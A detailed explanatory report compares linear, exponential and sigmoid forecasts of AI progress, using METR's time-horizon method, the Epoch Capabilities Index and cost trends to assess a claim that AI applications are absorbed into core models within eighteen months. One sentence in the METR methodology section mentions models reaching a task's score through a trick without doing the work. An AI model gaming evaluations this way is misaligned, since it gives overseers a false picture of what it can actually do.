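# Linear and exponential forecasts of AI progress, and the claim that applications are absorbed into core models within eighteen months

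## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, usually by extending the record of what earlier systems could do. Two claims about this progress are in dispute. The first is that AI capability grows exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in each equal period, while most people expect it to grow linearly, by about the same amount. A popular version, from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, is that "our brains tend to think in straight lines". The second claim concerns the software that companies build around AI models to get them to do things they cannot yet do reliably on their own. It holds that within about eighteen months, newer models or the model makers' own products will do those things anyway. This report calls that absorption.

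The second claim depends on the first. A product that makes up for models' weaknesses can stay useful long enough to justify building it if models improve only modestly in eighteen months, but probably not if they improve thirtyfold.

Capability has no natural unit, so any claim about its growth depends on how it is measured. This debate mostly relies on two measures. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

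### Linear, exponential and sigmoid growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period. Write y₀ for the starting value and a for the amount added per month, and after t months the quantity is

y(t) = y₀ + a·t

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Its natural description is the doubling time T, the time the quantity takes to double:

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

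Sigmoid growth follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off under a ceiling K. With r for the steepness and m for the month in which the curve reaches half its ceiling,

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 20. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. Linear growth appears on the same axis as a curve that flattens over time. A reader who overlooks the axis can therefore mistake exponential growth for linear growth.

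Early data can establish a sigmoid's doubling time quite well while leaving its ceiling almost wholly uncertain. Long before the midpoint m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to y ≈ K·e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling K and moving m later by one doubling time leaves this early curve unchanged. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives this as a reason for not fitting a sigmoid to its own measurements, because small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR adds that it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

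A sigmoid falls below its matching exponential by the same percentage that it has climbed towards its ceiling, so the gap is 5% at 5% of the ceiling and 50% at the midpoint. A 50% gap is a factor of two, which is roughly the error, in each direction, that Thomas Kwa of METR attaches to a single model's time horizon. One model's result might therefore not reveal the difference until about the midpoint. A long run of models would reveal the flattening sooner, because errors on successive models tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel in the trend.

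In a worked example, three forecasters start from a time horizon of one hour, about where the best public models stood in early 2025. The first expects it to gain an hour every seven months. The second expects it to double every seven months, the rate that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found for 2019 to 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The third expects it to double every 3.6 months, the rate given by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

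| Months later | One hour added every 7 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 12 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 18 | 3.6 hours | 5.9 hours | 32 hours |
| 36 | 6.1 hours | 35 hours | 1,024 hours |

The linear forecast and the slower exponential agree at seven months, and at eighteen they differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the error on one model. By then the two exponentials differ by more than a factor of five. Over the eighteen months in the absorption claim, the doubling time therefore affects the forecast more than the choice between a line and a slow exponential. By three years the shape matters much more, because the faster exponential reaches 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

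### How METR measures a time horizon

AI researchers normally track progress with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks. Models soon get nearly full marks on a benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old scores. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, no existing test was both easy enough to measure OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and hard enough to challenge Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 2025. METR therefore combined tests of very different difficulty and rated every task by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

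The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each task has clear instructions and an automatic scoring rule.

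METR then times contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most of the tasks, they work with the same instructions and tools as the AI, with bonuses for speed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (multiply the n times together and take the nth root). One very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than it would an ordinary mean.

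The human completion times are the least certain part of the procedure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts per task in the later, 228-task suite. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. The data are most limited for long tasks, where METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included them and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, so the horizon lengths are less certain than their growth rate.

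METR then connects each model to software that lets it act on a computer and has it attempt every task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, so a good partial answer on the hardest tasks counts as a fail. Reviewers also check for runs in which the model got the score by a trick without doing the work.

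With human times on one side and passes and fails on the other, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

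For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Those two figures imply a β very close to 1 (with natural logarithms), so the formula reduces to h / (h + t). The predicted success rate on a four-hour task is 59 / (59 + 240), or about one in five.

The logistic curve has the same S-shape as the sigmoid, but in METR's fit it runs across task lengths for a single model and has no bearing on whether progress will level off over the years. To find the trend over time, METR separately plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and draws a line through the points. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so nothing in the method pushes the points towards exponential growth.

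### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. An AI typically finishes the ones it can do several times faster. The most common misreading is that the horizon is how long an AI can run unattended. Banyan Hill's newsletter misreads it this way, presenting the chart as an answer to how long an AI can keep working before it makes mistakes. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them among a thousand workers.

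The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. So a model with a two-hour horizon can't reliably do every job shorter than two hours. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, which METR's suite is too small to measure. Task length is also based on how long the work takes someone new to the problem, such as a new hire or a freelancer. A person who already knows the project may need far less time.

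The estimates are also imprecise. Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that the models could not do, and by May 2026 it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

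### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index is built from scores on existing benchmarks and doesn't use human timings. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 benchmarks. Epoch compares their difficulty using models tested on more than one. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder. The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ(α · (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply scores respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, share a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected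 score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together and reports a range of plausible values for each model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Because those anchors are arbitrary, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks, which inflates its score on the index as it does on the benchmarks themselves.

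METR's formula and Epoch's have the same form, except that Epoch uses C where METR uses the logarithm of h. If both track the same underlying progress, a steady gain in ECI points corresponds to repeated doubling of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling. The same progress can therefore look linear on the ECI and exponential in hours, and there is disagreement about which scale better measures capability.

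### Core models, scaffolds and applications

Neither formula has a term for the software around a model, though the absorption claim is largely about that software. For example, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is built around a core model from the Claude series. By itself, the core model takes in text or images and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns the model into an agent. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with, say, a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model reports that it has finished. The scaffold also determines which tools to offer and what to keep when the conversation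 outgrows the model's memory.

The application is the product the customer gets. It combines the scaffold and model with an interface, permission settings, an account and billing. It counts as a frontier application if it gets the model to do something the bare model cannot yet do reliably.

METR measures time horizons for a model combined with a scaffold. Kwa and colleagues gave most models a deliberately basic scaffold that could do little more than run commands and manage the conversation in simple ways. In later evaluations, METR chooses among several scaffolds, including Claude Code. The choice has some effect on the measured horizon. When METR moved from its own testing platform to another in January 2026, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old one, which METR attributed to the scaffold and prompts. These shifts, such as o3's drop from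 94 minutes to 78, were small compared with the error ranges.

An application can be absorbed in two ways. Suppose a start-up sells a coding agent built on Claude. The next Claude model might do with a minimal scaffold what previously required the start-up's elaborate one. Or Anthropic might copy the feature into Claude Code, so customers would no longer need the start-up even if the core model had not improved. The eighteen-month claim covers both, so it is easier to satisfy than a claim about core models alone.

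## The case that progress is exponential

People who expect repeated doubling think past results are already enough to establish how fast core models improve, and that most observers misread those results. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who earlier helped build the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind, argued this in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The "again" refers to early 2020, when politicians, journalists and commentators went on treating Covid-19 as a remote or local problem, although anyone who extended the case numbers could see a global pandemic coming.

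Schrittwieser thinks people make the same mistake about AI. They see that models can write programs and design websites but still get things wrong, and conclude that models will never do this work as well as people, even though models could not do it at all a few years earlier. Or they talk to two consecutive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stalled.

METR's formula for a model's success rate helps explain why conversations are a poor guide to progress. Suppose one model has a time horizon of one hour and its successor two hours, and both have the slope METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a question that would take a person two minutes, the first model succeeds 97% of the time and the second 98%. On a four-hour task, they succeed 20% and 33% of the time. Most chat questions are short, so a user could miss a doubling. Successive releases also usually differ by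 less than a doubling. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the horizons of models released ten weeks apart differ by about a quarter.

Comparing models released further apart makes the change easier to see. In *The Recent History of AI in 32 Otters* (2025), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, collected several years of AI attempts at the same picture, an otter using wifi on a plane. The images show that progress was large, but they don't measure it, so they can't show whether it was exponential.

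Schrittwieser cited METR's original trend, which implied a horizon of two hours seven months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 had already passed that. To check that the trend wasn't limited to software, Schrittwieser also used OpenAI's GDPval, a test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in a little under half of the comparisons.

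Schrittwieser then extended the trends and expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, at least one model to match experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and models to frequently outperform experts by the end of 2027. Measured by METR's time horizons, the first forecast came true early. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, so this supports a looser version of his forecast. On the second forecast, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in about 71% of GDPval comparisons.

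Schrittwieser works for a company that benefits if people believe this argument, but his evidence came from an independent evaluator and a competitor. The larger weakness is that he extrapolates from the regularity of the trend without explaining what causes it. His comparison to Covid supports extending an exponential for a few more doublings, but not indefinitely, because Covid waves peaked.

### How METR's doubling time has changed

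The argument therefore depends on how regular the trend has been. METR has published several estimates, which cover different tasks and years.

| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (95% range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Original suite | Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
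| January 2026 | Enlarged suite | Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Original suite | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026 | Enlarged suite | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Up to late 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Kwa and colleagues already suspected in March 2025 that the trend had sped up the year before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that progress might be much faster, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by that summer, because AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and reinforcing what scored well. GPT-5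 reached a little over two hours. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, even though several companies had by then done training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. This favours a steady trend over one that depends on occasional breakthroughs.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their time horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new suite. The doubling time fell by about 20%, from 165 days to 131, so growth per day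 rose by about 26% rather than 20%.

METR combined the new measurements with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it could not easily run again, and got the same long-run doubling time as on the original suite, 196 days. The straight line fitted slightly worse than before, as one would expect if growth had sped up partway through. An average over 2019 to 2025 therefore hides the difference between the early years and the recent ones.

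The latest doubling time, 3.6 months or about 110 days, comes from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026. They used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The figure is much shorter than the long-run doubling time, longer than the 89 days from January, and almost the same as the 109 days that METR got for models since 2024 on the original suite. The estimates cover different tasks and models, so small differences between them mean little. Together, they suggest that growth sped up around 2024 and has since stayed at a doubling every three to four months, but they don't show the doubling time continuing to shrink.

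The 89-day estimate is also less certain than it looks. METR gave no error range for it, and it covers only about two years of models, so a few high or low measurements at either end can change the slope a good deal.

### Why the error ranges widened

METR calculates its error ranges by resampling. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, refits the curve each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. In January 2026, the upper limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.8 times the estimate of 60 minutes. Adding long tasks to the suite had narrowed the ranges for the newest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times on the enlarged one.

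The improvement lasted only weeks. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper limit was again more than five times the estimate.

Finding a model's horizon requires tasks that it often fails, and METR was running out of them. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR must extend the fitted curve past its data to find the task length at which the model would pass half the time. With the same slope as before, a model with a 24-hour horizon would pass 71% of ten-hour tasks, and a model with a 48-hour horizon would pass 83%. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so that 12-point difference amounts to fewer than four tasks. A couple of lucky runs, or one or two faulty tasks, could therefore account for much of the difference between one horizon and another twice as long.

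The lower limit is firmer, because a model that passes most ten-hour tasks is very unlikely to have a two-hour horizon, so most of the added uncertainty is on the upper side. The horizons are also less certain because most of the human completion times for long tasks were estimates. If those estimates were too high or too low, every horizon that depends on them would be too.

By April 2026, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview along with its 16-hour warning. Its page also listed three recent models without a horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and its record is incomplete.

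The longer tasks in the November suite deal with part of the problem. But timing people on long tasks is expensive, and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The 27-hour figure is more likely to fall within the range of the tasks than it would have been on the old suite, but it depends more on experts' guesses. It is also about three and a half eight-hour days, somewhat less than the working week in Faisal's title.

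### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

METR's estimates depend on which years the trend line covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a method that doesn't require choosing a starting year for the faster trend. It fits several curves to past data and checks which one best predicts results left out of the fit.

Epoch applied this to four measures, mostly covering 2023 onwards. The first two were its own index, the ECI, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several maths benchmarks, from school competition to research level. The fourth was based on WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch put the maths and WeirdML results on similar scales using the same statistical approach as for the ECI.

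A straight line on these scales already means exponential growth in hours, so "acceleration" means that the doubling time is getting shorter. Epoch tried eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Between them were curves that speed up gradually and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and companies began releasing them in 2024.

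For each measure, Epoch fitted every curve to the early data, predicted the next six months and recorded the error. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it had used all the data. For METR's horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024. This procedure penalises curves that fit past data closely but forecast badly, as more flexible curves tend to do.

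Companies now release models more often, and counting every release equally can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that kept only record-setting models and one that filled in values for each day between records. The main conclusions were the same each time. Epoch also removed single points or short stretches of data to check whether the winning curve depended on a few results.

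Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of straight lines fit best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump in performance, then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that keep accelerating also fit individual measures well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, because two straight lines imply that growth moved to a faster doubling time and stayed there, while a hyperbola implies that doublings will come ever closer together.

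Epoch is also cautious about the cause. Reasoning models appeared within a few months of developers using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, so the data can't show how much each change contributed. A more recent sign of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (range 1.5 to 2.8).

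WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has put little emphasis on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

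Steady growth in WeirdML scores can still mean exponential growth in time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into time horizons and finds that they double every 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. This is faster than METR's seven-month trend, although it covers only the period since 2023. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The dispute about acceleration is therefore mostly between one exponential and something faster, and the WeirdML result doesn't support linear growth in time horizons.

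The most important limitation is the choice of subjects. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. This makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch warns that skills that are harder to check may not have improved as fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further, arguing from internal data from OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmarks imply.

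### Checking a forecast from early 2025

A retrospective forecast shows how much the choice of curve would have mattered. Suppose someone in February 2025 knew only two of METR's time-horizon measurements: about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had just come out. The horizon had grown by 55 minutes in 23 months, or about 2.4 minutes a month. A linear forecast continues at that rate. Two exponential forecasts start from 59 minutes, one doubling every seven months and the other every four.

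| Date and model | Straight line | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 hours | 3.2 hours | 7.9 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
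| November 2026, best public models | 1.8 hours | 8 hours | 37 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The straight-line forecast was too low within six months. It fell below METR's range for GPT-5 and for both later Claude models, and by November 2026 the measured horizon was 15 times as long as the forecast. The forecast with a seven-month doubling time also fell below the range in the first three rows, though only slightly for GPT-5, and ended up too low by a factor of more than three. The forecast with a four-month doubling time stayed within the range in the first three rows and was about 40% too high in November. The measured horizon grew from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 21 months, which is one doubling every 4.4 months.

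The last row is harder to interpret than the others because METR had changed the tasks. But the new tasks would have had to inflate the horizon fifteenfold for the linear forecast to be right. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the largest change in any model's horizon was a little over twofold. The new tasks could much more easily explain the gap between 27 hours and 37. The first three misses are also not fully independent, because METR measured those models on many of the same tasks, and a mistake about how long a shared task takes humans would affect all of them.

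This comparison is somewhat unfair to the seven-month forecast, which used a rate from 2019 onwards, while the straight line used only the two most recent years. An exponential through the same two points as the straight line doubles every 5.9 months and reaches about 11 hours by November 2026. That is less than half of what METR measured, but six times the straight-line forecast. Someone with only those two points would have forecast much better by assuming a constant growth factor than a constant gain, even without noticing that growth had sped up.

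Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a similar forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

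Her original forecast now looks good. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her median and well inside her range, although it comes from different tasks. The estimate for one model that seemed far ahead of the trend ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show whether growth had sped up again.

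## The case that progress is linear, and the choice of scale

People who describe AI progress as linear can get a straight line from much the same models that METR tests. Epoch AI plotted the models that set new records on its index, the ECI, by release date. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

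Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and each scored within about two points of the linear trend, less than two months' progress. On this evidence, progress sped up once, when companies began training models to reason, and has been steady since.

Epoch AI also published a range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. For mid-November 2026, the range ran from 164.5 to 174, with 168 in the middle. Progress was behind the line at first. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5, but no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) then reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. That is at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the line, though they call it just one data point. Epoch AI had changed its scoring method in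 the meantime, but this moved scores by only about a point on average.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025 is based partly on models that the company had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, from public models alone, someone could still argue that progress stepped up once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace.

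### Percentage scores and their ceiling

A second argument for the linear view is based on ordinary benchmark scores. In early 2026, Mollick published charts of four benchmarks with exponential curves drawn through them. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) examines each chart.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores had risen from about 12% to 94%, and the exponential curve was too high for all eight of the latest models. A straight line would fit better, and an S-shaped curve better still. On GDPval, the exponential curve fitted five models closely, but it doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the curve was too high for the first and last models and too low for those in between. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, scores barely rose across four models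 over several years, then rose sharply within a month.

Most of these fits are judged by eye, from as few as five models. The essay's main point doesn't depend on statistics, though, because a score capped at 100% cannot keep doubling. Mollick had noted in a post on X that the improvement was technically logistic.

But a benchmark score can level off while models keep improving at a steady rate. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 in Epoch AI's formula. If the best model starts 21 index points below that difficulty and gains seven points every six months, its expected scores are 1%, 5%, 19%, 50%, 81%, 95% and 99%. The first two steps multiply the score by about four, the middle two add 31 percentage points each, and the last adds four. Someone could call the same steady progress exponential, linear or stalled, depending on when they looked. The essay is therefore right that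 Mollick's charts don't show exponential growth, but the charts don't show that AI is slowing either.

### What each gain costs

The linear view also has an explanation for the straight line. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Write I for intelligence, R for resources and k for a constant, and suppose that resources grow by a factor g each year from a starting value R₀:

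I = k · log R = k · log R₀ + (k · log g) · t

Exponentially growing inputs produce linear gains over time. Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had earlier drawn the same conclusion about research fields in general, calling it the "law of logarithmic returns".

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the computing power needed for AI scaling should temper people's admiration for it. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Under the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, the computing power required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of a model's error in predicting text.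 Halving the error therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power.

Strictly, that is a power law, not a logarithm, so exponential inputs still produce exponential gains, but very slow ones. Ord estimates that effective computing power grows about twelvefold a year, fourfold from using more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Accuracy would then grow by a factor of the 20th root of twelve each year, or about 13%, and take five and a half years to double. Over two or three years, that growth would look like a straight line.

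If a fixed logarithmic rule fully explained progress, index gains should slow whenever inputs grow more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rule would predict about half as much progress each year, but the ECI has risen more than twice as fast. World capacity is a crude measure of what goes into any one model, but the mismatch suggests that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning changed how much companies got from their computing power. Inputs may explain more of Anthropic's more recent acceleration. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it.

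Costs also rise when people use the models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to work out what agents cost per hour of human work. The human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, models ranged from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for o3. Costs were much higher near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it fails half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that the METR trend depends partly on unsustainable spending by companies, and that practical uses will fall further behind it. He also warns that the chart covers few models and that METR had only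 estimated the prices of OpenAI's.

Data from 2026 show the same rise in cost at the frontier. GPT-5.4's highest setting cost $8.08 per attempt on Pencil Puzzle Bench, compared with $0.28 for GPT-5.1 at medium effort a few months earlier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page gives the model the highest score of 73 models, 65, and the highest cost, $26.54 per task, with each task taking 44 minutes.

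However, the price of a given level of performance is falling quickly. According to Mollick's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), a correct GPQA answer used to cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that such prices are falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. Altman estimated that they fall tenfold every year. At that rate, work that costs $350 an hour when a model can first do it would fall to the human price of $120 an hour within about six months. Ord's gap between what is possible and what is affordable would stay under a year unless frontier costs passed $1,200 an hour.

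Whether the spending pays off also depends on what longer tasks are worth. If human wages per hour are constant, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, and more than doubling the cost is a bad bargain. A contributor to *The Scaling Sequence Discussion Thread* calls this an implausible simplification. One reason, according to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, is that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that no number of $100 queries could. Altman goes further and says that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The company he runs depends on investors believing this, but his position shows that someone can accept logarithmic returns and still expect enormous effects.

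### Converting index points into hours

The straight line on the ECI becomes an exponential in hours under the rule of about five points per doubling, which Naam gives for the 80% time horizon. With C for a model's score and h for its horizon, and C₀ and h₀ for those of an earlier model,

h = h₀ · 2^((C − C₀)/5)

At 5 points per doubling, a rise of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The older rate of 6 points a year gives one every ten months. METR's latest estimate, from direct measurement, is one every 3.6 months.

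The figure of five points per doubling is approximate. GPT-4 scored 126 and had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155 and had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. That is seven and a half doublings in 29 points, or a little under four points per doubling, which would put the doubling time at 3.3 months. (If the slope of METR's logistic curve stays the same, the 50% and 80% horizons double together.) The error range on Claude Opus 4.6 alone would allow about three to four and a half points per doubling.

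The rule is less accurate for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150, but METR measured a horizon of 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from GPT-5, the rule gives about 50 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169. The longest horizon METR reported for any public model in November was 27 hours, though on different tasks.

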